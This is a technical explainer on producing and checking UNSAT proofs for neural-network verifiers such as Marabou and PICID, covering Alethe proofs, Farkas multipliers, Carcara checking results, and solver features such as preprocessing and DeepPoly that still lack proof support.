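Alethe developed from the proof format of the SMT solver veriT. According to *Alethe* (2021), that format was then ten years old, and other solvers had begun to generate proofs in it.

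The checker reads two files. One contains the query in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, with an equation for each tableau row and an inequality for each bound. Each ReLU becomes an if-then-else formula:

if b ≥ 0 then f = b, else f ≤ 0.

The second case doesn't need to say f = 0, because the query already contains f ≥ 0.

The other file is the proof. It begins with assumptions, which must match the query, and continues with numbered steps. Each step contains a clause, the rule that justifies it and any earlier steps it uses. The last step must derive the empty clause.

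Two of Alethe's rules split an if-then-else formula into clauses. For a ReLU with input b and output f, the clauses are (b < 0 or f = b) and (b ≥ 0 or f ≤ 0). The Boolean variable r stands for b ≥ 0, so a ReLU whose input is exactly 0 counts as active.

### Adding multipliers for the bounds

Alethe has a rule for Farkas' lemma, called *la_generic*. Its clause means that at least one constraint in a list is false, and the checker tests this clause with the textbook form of the lemma from the second section.

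That form also needs multipliers for the bounds, which PICID calculates from Marabou's vector w. If x_j has the coefficient c_j in the combined row, PICID uses

- c_j for the bound u(x_j) − x_j ≥ 0 if c_j is positive, and
- −c_j for the bound x_j − l(x_j) ≥ 0 if c_j is negative.

The weighted sum is then U(w), the largest value that the combined row can take. We can verify this one variable at a time:

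```
c_j > 0:   c_j·x_j + c_j·(u(x_j) − x_j)     = c_j·u(x_j)
c_j < 0:   c_j·x_j + (−c_j)·(x_j − l(x_j))  = c_j·l(x_j)
```

Adding up the right sides gives U(w), which is negative for any valid leaf vector.

For the leaf where the first ReLU is active, the bound i2 ≥ 0 gets the multiplier 3 and the other five bounds get 1:

(i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o) + 3·i2 + i3 + a2 + (1 − i1) + (0 − a1) + (−2 − o) = −1.

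PICID leaves out every row and bound whose multiplier is 0. It calculates the coefficients with exact arithmetic, unlike the rest of the solver. Floating-point arithmetic could round a tiny nonzero coefficient to 0, and an exact checker would then reject the step because the variables don't cancel.

### The whole proof as resolution steps

The complete proof for the example is short enough to write out. To save space, the steps below omit the constraints of the query, which the real proof lists in each Farkas step and then removes by resolution:

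```
1   b1 < 0  or  f1 = b1      from the ReLU
2   f1 ≠ b1 or  a1 ≤ 0       Farkas, row 4
3   b1 < 0  or  a1 ≤ 0       resolve 1 and 2
4   a1 > 0                   Farkas, all five rows
5   b1 < 0                   resolve 3 and 4
6   b1 ≥ 0  or  f1 ≤ 0       from the ReLU
7   f1 > 0                   Farkas, row 3
8   b1 ≥ 0                   resolve 6 and 7
9   empty clause             resolve 5 and 8
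```

Steps 5 and 8 are the learned clauses (¬r1) and (r1).

PICID proves lemmas in the same way. One lemma in this example, mentioned earlier, deduces a2 ≤ 0 from b2 ≥ 0. To prove the causing bound, b2 ≥ 0, PICID assumes b2 < 0 in a Farkas step and uses row 2, where b2 = 2·i2 + i3 ≥ 0. Because the assumed inequality is strict, the weighted sum is 0 > 0, a contradiction. To prove the derived bound, a2 ≤ 0, PICID derives (b2 < 0 or a2 ≤ 0) from the second ReLU, as in steps 1 to 3, and resolves it with b2 ≥ 0. Neither leaf uses this lemma, so PICID would normally leave it out of the file.

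A lemma that depends on a decision becomes a longer clause. In the |x1| + |x2| network, for example, the first lemma would become "p1 is inactive or n1 ≤ 0", which is true everywhere in the search.

Translating the proofs into Alethe removes a weak point of Marabou's own format, whose checker needs a built-in list of permitted ReLU deductions. If a rule on that list were wrong, the checker would accept false lemmas. In Alethe, each deduction follows from the definition of the ReLU by rules that are not specific to neural networks.

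The remaining steps come from CaDiCaL, which logs every clause it derives in a format called LRAT. Each LRAT entry lists the earlier clauses that the derivation needs, so PICID can turn the entry directly into a resolution step. Resolution already relies on r being either true or false, so the proof doesn't need a separate argument that a split covers both phases.

PICID writes a lemma's proof only after analysis of a conflict or reason clause shows that the clause needs the lemma. Isac and colleagues had previously removed unused lemmas from Marabou's proof trees, but each leaf still needed its own refutation, whereas one learned clause in PICID can close many branches.

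### Holes

When a Farkas vector fails Marabou's own test, PICID writes the clause with the rule *hole*, which means that the step has no proof.

A proof with holes still limits where a counterexample can be. If every other step is correct, the empty clause follows from the query together with the clauses in the holes. A counterexample would satisfy the query, so it would have to violate at least one of those clauses. Suppose the only hole is the clause (¬r1 or r7). Then any counterexample has the first ReLU active and the seventh inactive, so a user needs to search only that part of the query again.

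A common format also makes it easier to fill the gap left by a failed leaf with an SMT solver's proof, as Isac and colleagues proposed in 2022. Such a proof needs only the theory of linear arithmetic, which cvc5's *Proof format* documentation lists among those its Alethe proofs support.

### What Carcara adds

Carcara is an independent checker for Alethe proofs, developed by SMITE, a research group at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil. It reports one of three results:

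- *valid* if it checked every step and found no errors,
- *invalid* if it found an error, and
- *holey* if it found no errors but some steps have no proof or use a rule it doesn't support.

Carcara uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't make it accept a false Farkas step. People also use it to check proofs unrelated to neural networks, which gives them more chances to find its bugs. In a test on 39,229 proofs from veriT, it rejected 378 because of incorrect steps.

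No one has formally verified Carcara. The Imandra checker has a machine-checked correctness theorem that doesn't cover lemmas, so users have to choose between a verified checker for proofs without lemmas and an unverified one for fuller proofs. They may eventually be able to avoid this choice, because the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL can reconstruct Alethe proofs and check them with its small core. Isac and colleagues mention this possibility but don't report trying it on PICID's proofs. Reconstruction in a proof assistant is also usually much slower than checking with Carcara.

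### Proofs from parallel workers

PICID can first split a hard query into several subqueries and queue them. Each worker takes a subquery, solves it, and then takes another. Every subquery gets its own SAT solver, which starts with that subquery's splits as assumptions. The workers don't preprocess their subqueries again, so a Boolean variable refers to the same ReLU in every subquery.

All workers write to one proof file. If any of them finds a counterexample, the query is SAT and PICID deletes the file. If all subqueries are UNSAT, one worker adds the final steps. Suppose the initial splits were on the first two ReLUs. The four subproofs then end with the clauses

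(¬r1 or ¬r2), (¬r1 or r2), (r1 or ¬r2) and (r1 or r2).

Resolving the first two gives (¬r1), resolving the last two gives (r1), and resolving these results gives the empty clause.

The workers don't yet share learned clauses, so two workers may prove nearly the same lemma separately. The file then contains both proofs. Isac and colleagues suspect that this is why proofs from parallel runs take longer to check, and they plan to let workers share clauses along with their proofs.

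### How many queries PICID solved

Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four benchmarks from the verification competition. Three of them, ACAS Xu, CERSYVE and SafeNLP, also appeared in the minimisation experiments, though CERSYVE has 20 queries here instead of 12. The fourth, MNIST_FC, consists of digit classifiers with 512 or 1,024 ReLUs. Each of its properties can be violated in nine ways, which PICID can't yet handle in one query, so the researchers split each property into nine queries.

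They compared PICID with two versions of proof-producing Marabou, one using its native format and one writing Alethe. Every run had 32 GB of memory. The time limit was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC and 30 minutes for the others, and the parallel version used 16 cores. The table shows the numbers of SAT and UNSAT answers:

| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou, native | Marabou, Alethe | PICID | PICID, parallel |
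|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 40 / 87 | 40 / 82 | 42 / 95 | 45 / 110 |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 10 / 8 | 10 / 7 | 10 / 8 | 10 / 10 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 577 / 209 | 578 / 202 | 620 / 246 | 632 / 263 |
| MNIST_FC | 540 | 35 / 165 | 36 / 165 | 25 / 209 | 54 / 215 |

Even without parallel workers, PICID returned UNSAT on more queries than Marabou with Alethe on every benchmark. It did worse on the SAT queries of MNIST_FC, finding 25 counterexamples where Marabou with Alethe found 36. Learned clauses help rule out regions, but finding a counterexample depends on reaching the right region early, and clause learning changes the order of the search.

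### Solving and checking times

The next table gives average times in seconds for UNSAT queries that all versions solved. Carcara checked the proofs on a single thread, with up to 64 GB of memory.

| Benchmark | Marabou, native: solving | Marabou, Alethe: solving + checking | PICID: solving + checking | PICID, parallel: solving + checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 366 | 522 + 395 | 226 + 114 | 128 + 288 |
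| CERSYVE | 104 | 174 + 103 | 64 + 27 | 30 + 27 |
| SafeNLP | 60 | 94 + 62 | 19 + 10 | 9 + 15 |
| MNIST_FC | 290 | 343 + 8 | 75 + 3 | 50 + 8 |

Writing Alethe instead of the native format made Marabou 18% to 67% slower on these averages, because it has to calculate the extra multipliers exactly and write a large file. Clause learning more than offset this slowdown, making PICID 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou with Alethe and also faster than Marabou with its native proofs.

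Using 16 cores made solving only 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast on average. On ACAS Xu, the parallel version took longer to produce a checked answer, 416 seconds instead of 340, because its proofs took more than twice as long to check. These averages exclude the queries that only the parallel version solved, where the extra cores matter most.

### How many proofs were valid

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the proofs were valid. The detailed results show what this percentage covers:

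| Result | PICID | PICID, parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 500 | 527 |
| Holey | 2 | 3 |
| Invalid | 2 | 2 |
| Checker ran out of time or memory | 0 | 12 |
| No proof, because preprocessing gave the answer | 54 | 54 |
| All UNSAT answers | 558 | 598 |

Of the proofs that Carcara finished checking, 99.2% were valid without parallel workers and 99.1% with them. Valid proofs cover 90% and 88% of all UNSAT answers, respectively. These shares are lower mostly because PICID's proofs don't cover preprocessing.

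The failures were also unevenly distributed. On ACAS Xu, SafeNLP and MNIST_FC together, only one of the proofs that Carcara finished checking was not valid, and it came from the ACAS Xu query that had caused numerical trouble in earlier experiments. On CERSYVE, only five of PICID's eight proofs were valid, and only six of ten when it ran with parallel workers. Users with networks like CERSYVE's will probably need the checker.

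Carcara rejected the proofs of two CERSYVE queries that only PICID had reported as UNSAT. Isac and colleagues don't say which steps failed. Marabou tests its vectors before writing them, but it may use floating-point arithmetic, and a vector that passes such a test can still fail an exact check.

The query that PICID wrongly reported as UNSAT also belongs to CERSYVE, and Marabou had found a counterexample for it. PICID's proof had holes, so Carcara did not report it as valid. Without the proof, nothing would have distinguished PICID's answer from its other UNSAT results. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability in the parts of the search that the holes mark.

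### The comparison with NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT also learns clauses from conflicts. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes proofs for such verifiers. NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, 135 of them UNSAT, and averaged 76 seconds per UNSAT answer. The parallel version of PICID solved 155 queries and averaged 618 seconds per UNSAT answer.

The order is reversed for proofs, with PICID ahead of NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT produced no proof for 55 of its UNSAT answers, and its checker ran out of time or memory on another 22, which left 58 checked proofs. PICID produced 94 valid proofs without parallel workers and 98 with them. On the queries that all tools solved, checking took an average of 731 seconds for NeuralSAT and 114 seconds for PICID.

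But these numbers aren't directly comparable, because NeuralSAT's proofs contain less detail and its checker has to call an optimiser repeatedly to fill in the missing reasoning. The optimiser uses floating-point numbers, so a "valid" result from this checker offers less assurance than one from Carcara. Technical problems also prevented Isac and colleagues from generating NeuralSAT proofs for the other three benchmarks, so the comparison covers only one set of small networks. It doesn't establish which approach would do better on larger networks, where NeuralSAT's faster search might matter more.

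### Reusing conflicts in later queries

Users often run a verifier on a series of similar queries. For example, they may try one radius after another to find how far an input can change before the network's answer does. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) enabled Marabou to keep its conflict clauses between such queries.

A clause remains correct if the new query is a *refinement* of the old one, meaning that it concerns the same network and its input and output regions lie inside the old ones. Any solution of the new query also solves the old one with the same phases, so if the old query has no solution with certain phases, neither does the new one.

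Reusing clauses reduced the average time to determine a robustness radius for a digit classifier from 316 to 234 seconds. In a spacecraft docking task where Marabou repeatedly divides the input region, it reduced the average time from 84 to 44 seconds.

Elsaleh and colleagues did not minimise their clauses, so each clause lists every decision on its path. Such a clause is useless within the same search but can save work in a later one. Most of the clauses had little effect, however. In the robustness experiment, Marabou recorded an average of 107 conflicts per task, and the inherited clauses closed a branch or fixed a phase only about eight times. PICID's shorter clauses would probably apply more often.

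Elsaleh and colleagues don't describe proofs for reused clauses, but extending PICID's format to them looks feasible. Refinement only tightens bounds, so if both queries have the same tableau, a Farkas vector that proves a clause for the old query also proves it for the new one. Only the bounds in the Alethe steps change. The new proof file would have to include these steps, since Carcara can't rely on a clause from another file.

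### Looking ahead for lemmas

PICID learns a clause only after reaching a contradiction. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for clauses before the main search. Their version of Marabou tries each open ReLU in both phases and tightens the bounds. If one phase leads to a contradiction, the ReLU must be in the other. If making one ReLU (r1) active forces another (r2) to be active, the solver records the clause (¬r1 or r2).

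These clauses can shorten the ones PICID learns. Resolving (¬r1 or r2) with the learned clause (¬r1 or ¬r2 or ¬r3) gives (¬r1 or ¬r3), which excludes twice as many phase combinations. The solver can also test whether some of a clause's phases already contradict each other. Davis and Wu's method shortened 93% to 96% of the clauses it processed on the three benchmarks they ran with Marabou, so PICID's analysis leaves many unnecessary decisions in its clauses.

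With a limit of 20 minutes per query, the number of UNSAT answers rose from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu, from 102 to 137 on MNIST networks, and from 242 to 266 on SafeNLP. The number of SAT answers on SafeNLP fell from 596 to 575, which Davis and Wu attribute to chance changes in the search order.

Davis and Wu don't describe any proof output. The resolution step above would be easy to write in Alethe, but the proof would also have to justify the clause (¬r1 or r2). PICID finds such clauses with a short simplex run and DeepPoly, a method that bounds each neuron's output between linear functions of earlier neurons. Simplex already produces a Farkas vector when it finds a contradiction, but each DeepPoly bound would need a derivation, which PICID does not yet record.

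## Which parts of the solver does the proof still not cover?

Marabou's proofs cover the splits, the bounds the solver deduces after each split, and the contradictions at the leaves of the search tree. They don't cover some of the components that make the solver faster. In proof mode, a user has to trust some of these components, such as preprocessing, and do without others, such as the more powerful methods of bound tightening.

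The table shows which features had proof support each year. PICID has its own column because its proofs cover different features from Marabou's native proofs. Where a year's publications do not mention a feature, the table repeats its last known status. A question mark means that no status had been published by that year.

| Feature | Native, 2022 | Native, 2024 | Native, 2025 | Native, 2026 | PICID, 2026 |
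|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | no | no | no | no | no |
| Interval tightening on tableau rows | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Network-level propagation (DeepPoly/CROWN) | no | no | no | no | not used |
| DeepSoI search | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| External LP solvers | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Parallel solving | ? | no | no | no | yes |
| Max, absolute value, sign, leaky ReLU | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
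| Rounding and clipping | no | no | no | no | no |
| Sigmoid and tanh | no | no | no | no | no |

In 2024, Wu and colleagues listed six types of constraint with proof support: ReLU, the four functions in the table's seventh row, and general "either-or" constraints. Their list omits rounding and clipping, although Marabou can already split on both. Clipping has three linear pieces, and rounding has finitely many on a bounded range, so both should fit into a proof tree once someone writes the rules.

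The latest source on the native proofs is a July 2026 workshop tutorial, *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026). It lists the command-line option for proofs with the note "no SnC", where SnC is split-and-conquer, Marabou's main parallel mode. PICID writes proofs in parallel, but only for ReLU networks. A user with a max-pooling network therefore has to choose between getting a proof and using several processor cores.

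### A proof of the rewritten query

Marabou's preprocessor makes several passes over the query. One adds the auxiliary variables. Another repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints. If this fixes a ReLU's phase, the preprocessor replaces the ReLU with a linear constraint. Finally, it merges variables that are always equal, eliminates those that can take only one value, and renumbers the rest.

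The preprocessor keeps a map from the old variable numbers to the new ones, which Marabou uses to translate a counterexample back to the original query. Marabou does not translate proofs of UNSAT back, so they are still about the rewritten query, and the checker also starts from that query.

In the running example, propagation alone settles the question:

```
row 1:         b1 = x1 − x2           so b1 is in [1, 4]
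first ReLU:    b1 ≥ 1, so f1 = b1     so f1 is in [1, 4]
row 2:         b2 = −2·f1             so b2 is in [−8, −2]
second ReLU:   b2 ≤ −2                so f2 = 0
```

This contradicts f2 ≥ 0.25, so Marabou can answer UNSAT before the search begins. The proofs of this query in earlier sections are valid, but Marabou would not record any of them with preprocessing on.

The same thing happens on real benchmarks, so users get no proof for the easiest queries. Isac and colleagues report 54 PICID answers that lack a proof for this reason. Of these, 46 were on SafeNLP, where they made up almost a fifth of the UNSAT answers, and 8 were on MNIST_FC.

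If preprocessing does not settle a query, Marabou records a proof, but its vectors refer to different rows and variables from those of the original query. Suppose that the preprocessor had stopped after fixing the first ReLU in the running example. It would merge b1 with f1 and y with f2, and eliminate a1, which is always 0. The nine variables and five rows would shrink to six variables and three rows:

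```
x1 − x2 − f1 = 0
−2·f1 − b2   = 0
f2 − b2 − a2 = 0
```

If the solver then makes the second ReLU active, the vector (−2, 1, 0) gives −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2, which is at most −2. In the original tableau, the corresponding vector is (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0). The additional 2 multiplies row 4, f1 − b1 − a1 = 0, which justified merging b1 with f1. A proof about the original query has to include this multiplier.

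The variable numbers change too. If we number the original variables from 0 in the order x1, x2, b1, f1, b2, f2, y, a1, a2, then variable 4 is b2, but in the rewritten query it is f2. A leaf that refers to variable 4 therefore means something different in each query.

A bug in the preprocessor could lead to a false UNSAT that the checker accepts. Suppose the query is whether y can be between 0 and 0.5. The answer is SAT, because the network always outputs 0. If the preprocessor wrongly treated the second ReLU as active and merged f2 with b2, y would equal b2, which is at most −2. The rewritten query would be UNSAT, and Marabou could produce a valid proof of that.

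### What a proof of preprocessing would contain

To carry UNSAT back from the rewritten query to the original one, a proof has to show that every solution of the original query gives a solution of the rewritten one. Adding auxiliary variables is the easy part, since any solution can be extended by setting a = f − b. The other changes need more:

- for each tightened bound, a Farkas vector or a ReLU lemma,
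- for each ReLU replaced by a linear constraint, a proof of the bound on b that fixes its phase,
- for each merged pair of variables, a proof that their difference is always 0,
- for each eliminated variable, proofs of equal lower and upper bounds, and
- the map from old variable numbers to new ones.

In the example, the proof for merging b1 with f1 would start with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which gives b1 ≥ 1. A ReLU lemma then gives a1 ≤ 0. The query already contains a1 ≥ 0, so a1 = 0 and row 4 becomes f1 − b1 = 0.

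A checker could verify these steps separately and then continue with the rewritten query. Alternatively, Marabou could translate the finished proof back into the original variables and store the preprocessor's deductions as lemmas at the root. The native checker would then need few or no changes, because it can already check Farkas vectors and ReLU lemmas. Many of the deductions would probably be unnecessary, and the dependency analysis described earlier could remove them.

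Isac and colleagues leave preprocessing to future work and note that producing proofs for this stage has also been hard in SMT solvers. It looks easier in Marabou, because its preprocessor handles a few kinds of constraint instead of arbitrary formulas. But Marabou would have to record a justification for every change the preprocessor makes, including each step of the repeated bound propagation.

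The current proofs rely on the auxiliary variables that the preprocessor adds, so switching off the whole preprocessor would not be a good solution. A restricted mode that adds these variables and leaves the rest of the query unchanged would close most of the gap, but the search would be slower.

### Bounds from the whole network

Marabou also has a component that tightens bounds by analysing the network layer by layer. According to Wu and colleagues, it runs whenever the search reaches a new state and passes the tighter bounds to the solver immediately. Marabou offers seven such analyses and uses DeepPoly/CROWN by default. The resulting bounds can fix phases or refute a subquery before the solver has to split.

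The simplest of the seven analyses, interval propagation, needs nothing beyond Farkas vectors and ReLU lemmas. DeepPoly needs something new because it replaces each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose that b is between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. The ReLU's graph then runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (u, u). It lies on or below the straight line between its two endpoints, so

f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l).

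We can check this for each phase. If b ≥ 0, then f = b, and multiplying out reduces the inequality to b ≤ u. If b < 0, then f = 0, and the inequality reduces to b ≥ l. Both are true by assumption.

The lower lines need no new rule. DeepPoly and CROWN use lines of the form f ≥ s·b with a slope s between 0 and 1, and these already follow from the bounds f ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0:

f − s·b = (1 − s)·f + s·a ≥ 0.

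The upper line is different. It is not a variable bound, because it relates f to b, and it is not a tableau row, because it is an inequality that does not follow from the query's linear constraints. The auxiliary variable shows what it adds. Substituting b = f − a and rearranging gives

f/u + a/(−l) ≤ 1.

The existing ReLU rules can prove f ≤ u and a ≤ −l separately, which confines the pair (f, a) to a rectangle. The upper line cuts this rectangle in half along its diagonal, excluding points where f and a are both large. Such points cannot occur in a ReLU because one of f and a is always 0.

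### A refutation without a split

The upper lines can help a lot. Without them, the proof for the earlier |x1| + |x2| network, with y = p1 + n1 + p2 + n2 and a query for y ≥ 2.5, needed a split and five lemmas.

The four neurons' inputs are x1, −x1, x2 and −x2, so l = −1 and u = 1 for each of them, and the upper lines give

p1 ≤ (x1 + 1)/2 and n1 ≤ (−x1 + 1)/2.

Adding these inequalities cancels x1 and leaves p1 + n1 ≤ 1. Similarly, p2 + n2 ≤ 1. Therefore y ≤ 2, which refutes the query without any split.

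To fit this argument into Marabou's format, the proof needs a new variable t and a new row for each upper line. Multiplying the inequality by u − l avoids a division and gives

(u − l)·f − u·b − t = 0, with t ≤ −u·l.

For the four neurons in the example, this becomes 2·f − b − t = 0 with t ≤ 1. The Farkas vector then has the multiplier 1 for the output row p1 + n1 + p2 + n2 − y = 0, −0.5 for each of the four new rows, and 0.5 for each of the four rows that define the neurons' inputs. Everything else cancels, and the sum is

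0.5·(t1 + t2 + t3 + t4) − y ≤ 0.5·4 − 2.5 = −0.5.

A checker for such proofs would need three things:

1. **Proofs of l and u.** Each needs a Farkas vector, just like the causing bound of a lemma.
2. **A rule for the upper line.** After confirming that l < 0 < u and that the query contains f = ReLU(b), the checker builds the new row and the bound on t itself. It should not copy them from the solver, because a rounding error in the row could exclude a value that the network really produces.
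3. **Farkas vectors over the enlarged matrix.** They need an additional entry for each new row.

The order of these steps matters, as it does for lemmas. In a deep network, DeepPoly may use the upper lines of the first layer to compute the bounds l and u for the second. The proofs of these bounds then need the enlarged matrix, so the checker must accept the lines of the first layer before checking those of the second.

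Finding the multipliers should take little extra work. To bound a neuron, DeepPoly works backwards through the network and replaces each f in its current expression with one of the lines for that ReLU. The coefficient of f when it is replaced determines the multiplier of the line's row, so the solver would only have to keep these coefficients.

### Why these proofs could become large

Isac and colleagues call methods of this kind "intrinsically complex to prove". The rule for ReLUs is short, as the two-phase argument above shows, but the number of lines is probably the larger problem.

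A split tightens bounds, which changes l and u for many ReLUs and therefore the coefficients in their new rows. The auxiliary variables had made it possible to keep the same matrix throughout the search, but these lines would give each node of the proof tree its own rows. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and a tableau of about 605 rows. If all the ReLUs were open, storing one vector for each l and one for each u would take

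300 × 2 × 605 × 8 ≈ 2.9 million bytes

per node, even without entries for the new rows. The average proof in the 2022 experiments had about 13,000 leaves, so its tree had about 26,000 nodes. At 2.9 MB per node, the proof would take about 75 GB.

A real proof should be much smaller. ReLUs with fixed phases need no upper line, many vectors contain mostly zeros, and a leaf may use only a few of the lines. A child can also reuse its parent's lines, which remain valid but may be looser than new ones. If tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, the whole proof could shrink. No one has published an experiment that measures this trade-off for Marabou.

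Elboher and colleagues mention another approach, a language for writing verifiers of this kind and proving their methods sound. One proof in that language could show that the rule for the upper line is sound for every network. A proof of an individual answer would still have to show that the solver applied the rule to correct values of l and u.

Sigmoid and tanh also need linear relaxations, which Marabou can refine during the search by adding linear constraints. Proving those constraints would be harder than for a ReLU because both functions involve exponentials, which a checker cannot calculate exactly with fractions. The checker would need provable upper and lower bounds on their values.

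### DeepSoI, Gurobi and parallel workers

Some of the question marks in the table stand for easier problems than others. For example, if DeepSoI gets stuck while searching for an assignment, the solver splits, and the proof has to cover only the two children, not the search.

DeepSoI searches within a convex relaxation of the current constraints, and it needs a proof when this linear problem has no solution. An ordinary Farkas vector is enough if the relaxation uses only tableau rows and variable bounds. If the relaxation includes upper lines like those above, the proof also needs the rule for those lines.

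Some uses of external solvers would be easier to cover than others. Marabou can use Gurobi to solve linear problems for DeepSoI, and four of the seven network-level analyses also depend on an external solver. When Gurobi finds a linear problem infeasible, it can return Farkas multipliers, which Marabou could in principle copy into its own proof. But Marabou can also pass Gurobi the whole problem, including the choice of phases. Gurobi then does its own branching, so the proof would need a record of that search too.

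Covering parallel solving mainly requires a way to combine the workers' proofs, which PICID already has. Native Marabou's proof format would also need a node for splits on input ranges. For networks with at most ten inputs, such as ACAS Xu, Marabou's split-and-conquer mode makes these splits by default instead of splitting on ReLUs. The Imandra checker already accepts them.

Marabou's other parallel mode should be easier to support. Each worker tries to solve the whole query with a different random seed, so the first to return UNSAT could supply a complete proof by itself.

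### Proving a smaller network instead

Elboher and colleagues suggest a way to bring another unsupported technique into the proofs. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), they replace the network with a smaller, *abstract* network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the abstract network can't violate the property, neither can the original. The complete proof therefore has two parts:

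- a proof that the abstract network satisfies the property, and
- a proof that the abstract network over-approximates the original.

An existing proof-producing verifier can supply the first part. To supply the second, the researchers wrote rules for CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that shrinks networks by merging neurons with similar output ranges. It removes these neurons and adds their possible contribution to the next layer as an interval.

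In the paper's example, three hidden neurons feed into an output neuron with weights 1, 1 and −5. Over the input region, the first two always output 0 and the third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output neuron. The abstract network drops all three neurons and lets the output neuron's bias take any value in this interval. It can produce every output of the original network, but also some that the original cannot.

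Marabou can represent the interval by adding an extra input variable p, where −0.55 ≤ p ≤ −0.45, to the output neuron's equation. The Farkas vectors work as before because p is another bounded variable in a tableau row. Marabou can also replace the equation with two inequalities.

The paper's demonstration of this encoding wrongly lets p range from −0.05 to 0.45, which is the interval it had calculated for the neuron's whole output, not for its bias. With the three neurons removed, this mistake would exclude the original network's true output for some inputs. A checker for the second part of the proof should catch such an error, because it recalculates the interval from the removed neurons' ranges and weights.

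To check the abstraction, the checker starts with the original network and treats each bias as an interval containing a single number. It then goes through the layers and confirms, for each merge, that the remaining weights have not changed and that the new interval covers the contribution of the removed neurons. The checker doesn't have to choose which neurons to merge, and because it does not search, exact arithmetic is practical.

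The proposed algorithm first solves the abstract query without recording a proof. If the answer is SAT, it tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample fails this test, it is *spurious*, and the algorithm makes the abstract network more precise and tries again. If the answer is UNSAT, the algorithm generates both parts of the proof. This avoids recording proofs for failed attempts and means the first run can use a faster verifier that produces no proofs. But the proof-producing verifier, which has fewer features, then has to solve the final abstract query again.

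The paper contains the rules, the two encodings and a worked example, but no implementation or measurements. The researchers expect smaller proofs because the abstract networks are smaller. This is plausible when many neurons behave alike, but a property with a narrow margin might need an abstract network almost as large as the original. The proofs would still not cover preprocessing, because Marabou would preprocess the abstract query as well.

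### What the missing features cost

No published experiment compares Marabou with and without the features that lack proofs, and the 5.7% overhead from 2022 probably measures only record-keeping.

The closest comparison is between PICID and NeuralSAT, which does use symbolic bound propagation. On the ACAS Xu queries that every tool in the PICID experiments found to be UNSAT, the average solving times were:

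| Tool | Average time |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 49 s |
| PICID with 16 cores | 128 s |
| PICID | 226 s |

Isac and colleagues ran all these experiments on CPUs, so a graphics card does not explain the difference. They attribute PICID's weaker scaling to its lack of symbolic methods. But the tools also differ in how they search and how their developers optimised them, so the missing symbolic bounds may not explain the whole factor of 4.6.

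Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, with one core and a one-hour limit for each query. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. These figures combine the effects of many changes, some of which, such as DeepPoly, do not help in proof mode. Others do, including splits that add no rows and a bound-propagation pass in the preprocessor that became about 60 times faster.

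The proof-producing version of Marabou also appears to handle a narrower range of networks than the full version. The full version came second in the 2023 verification competition, solving 594 instances to the winner's 721. Isac and colleagues included only four competition benchmarks in their 2025 minimisation experiments because the proof-producing version didn't scale well enough on the others. Proof size explains part of this difference, so these results don't show how much of it comes from the missing features.
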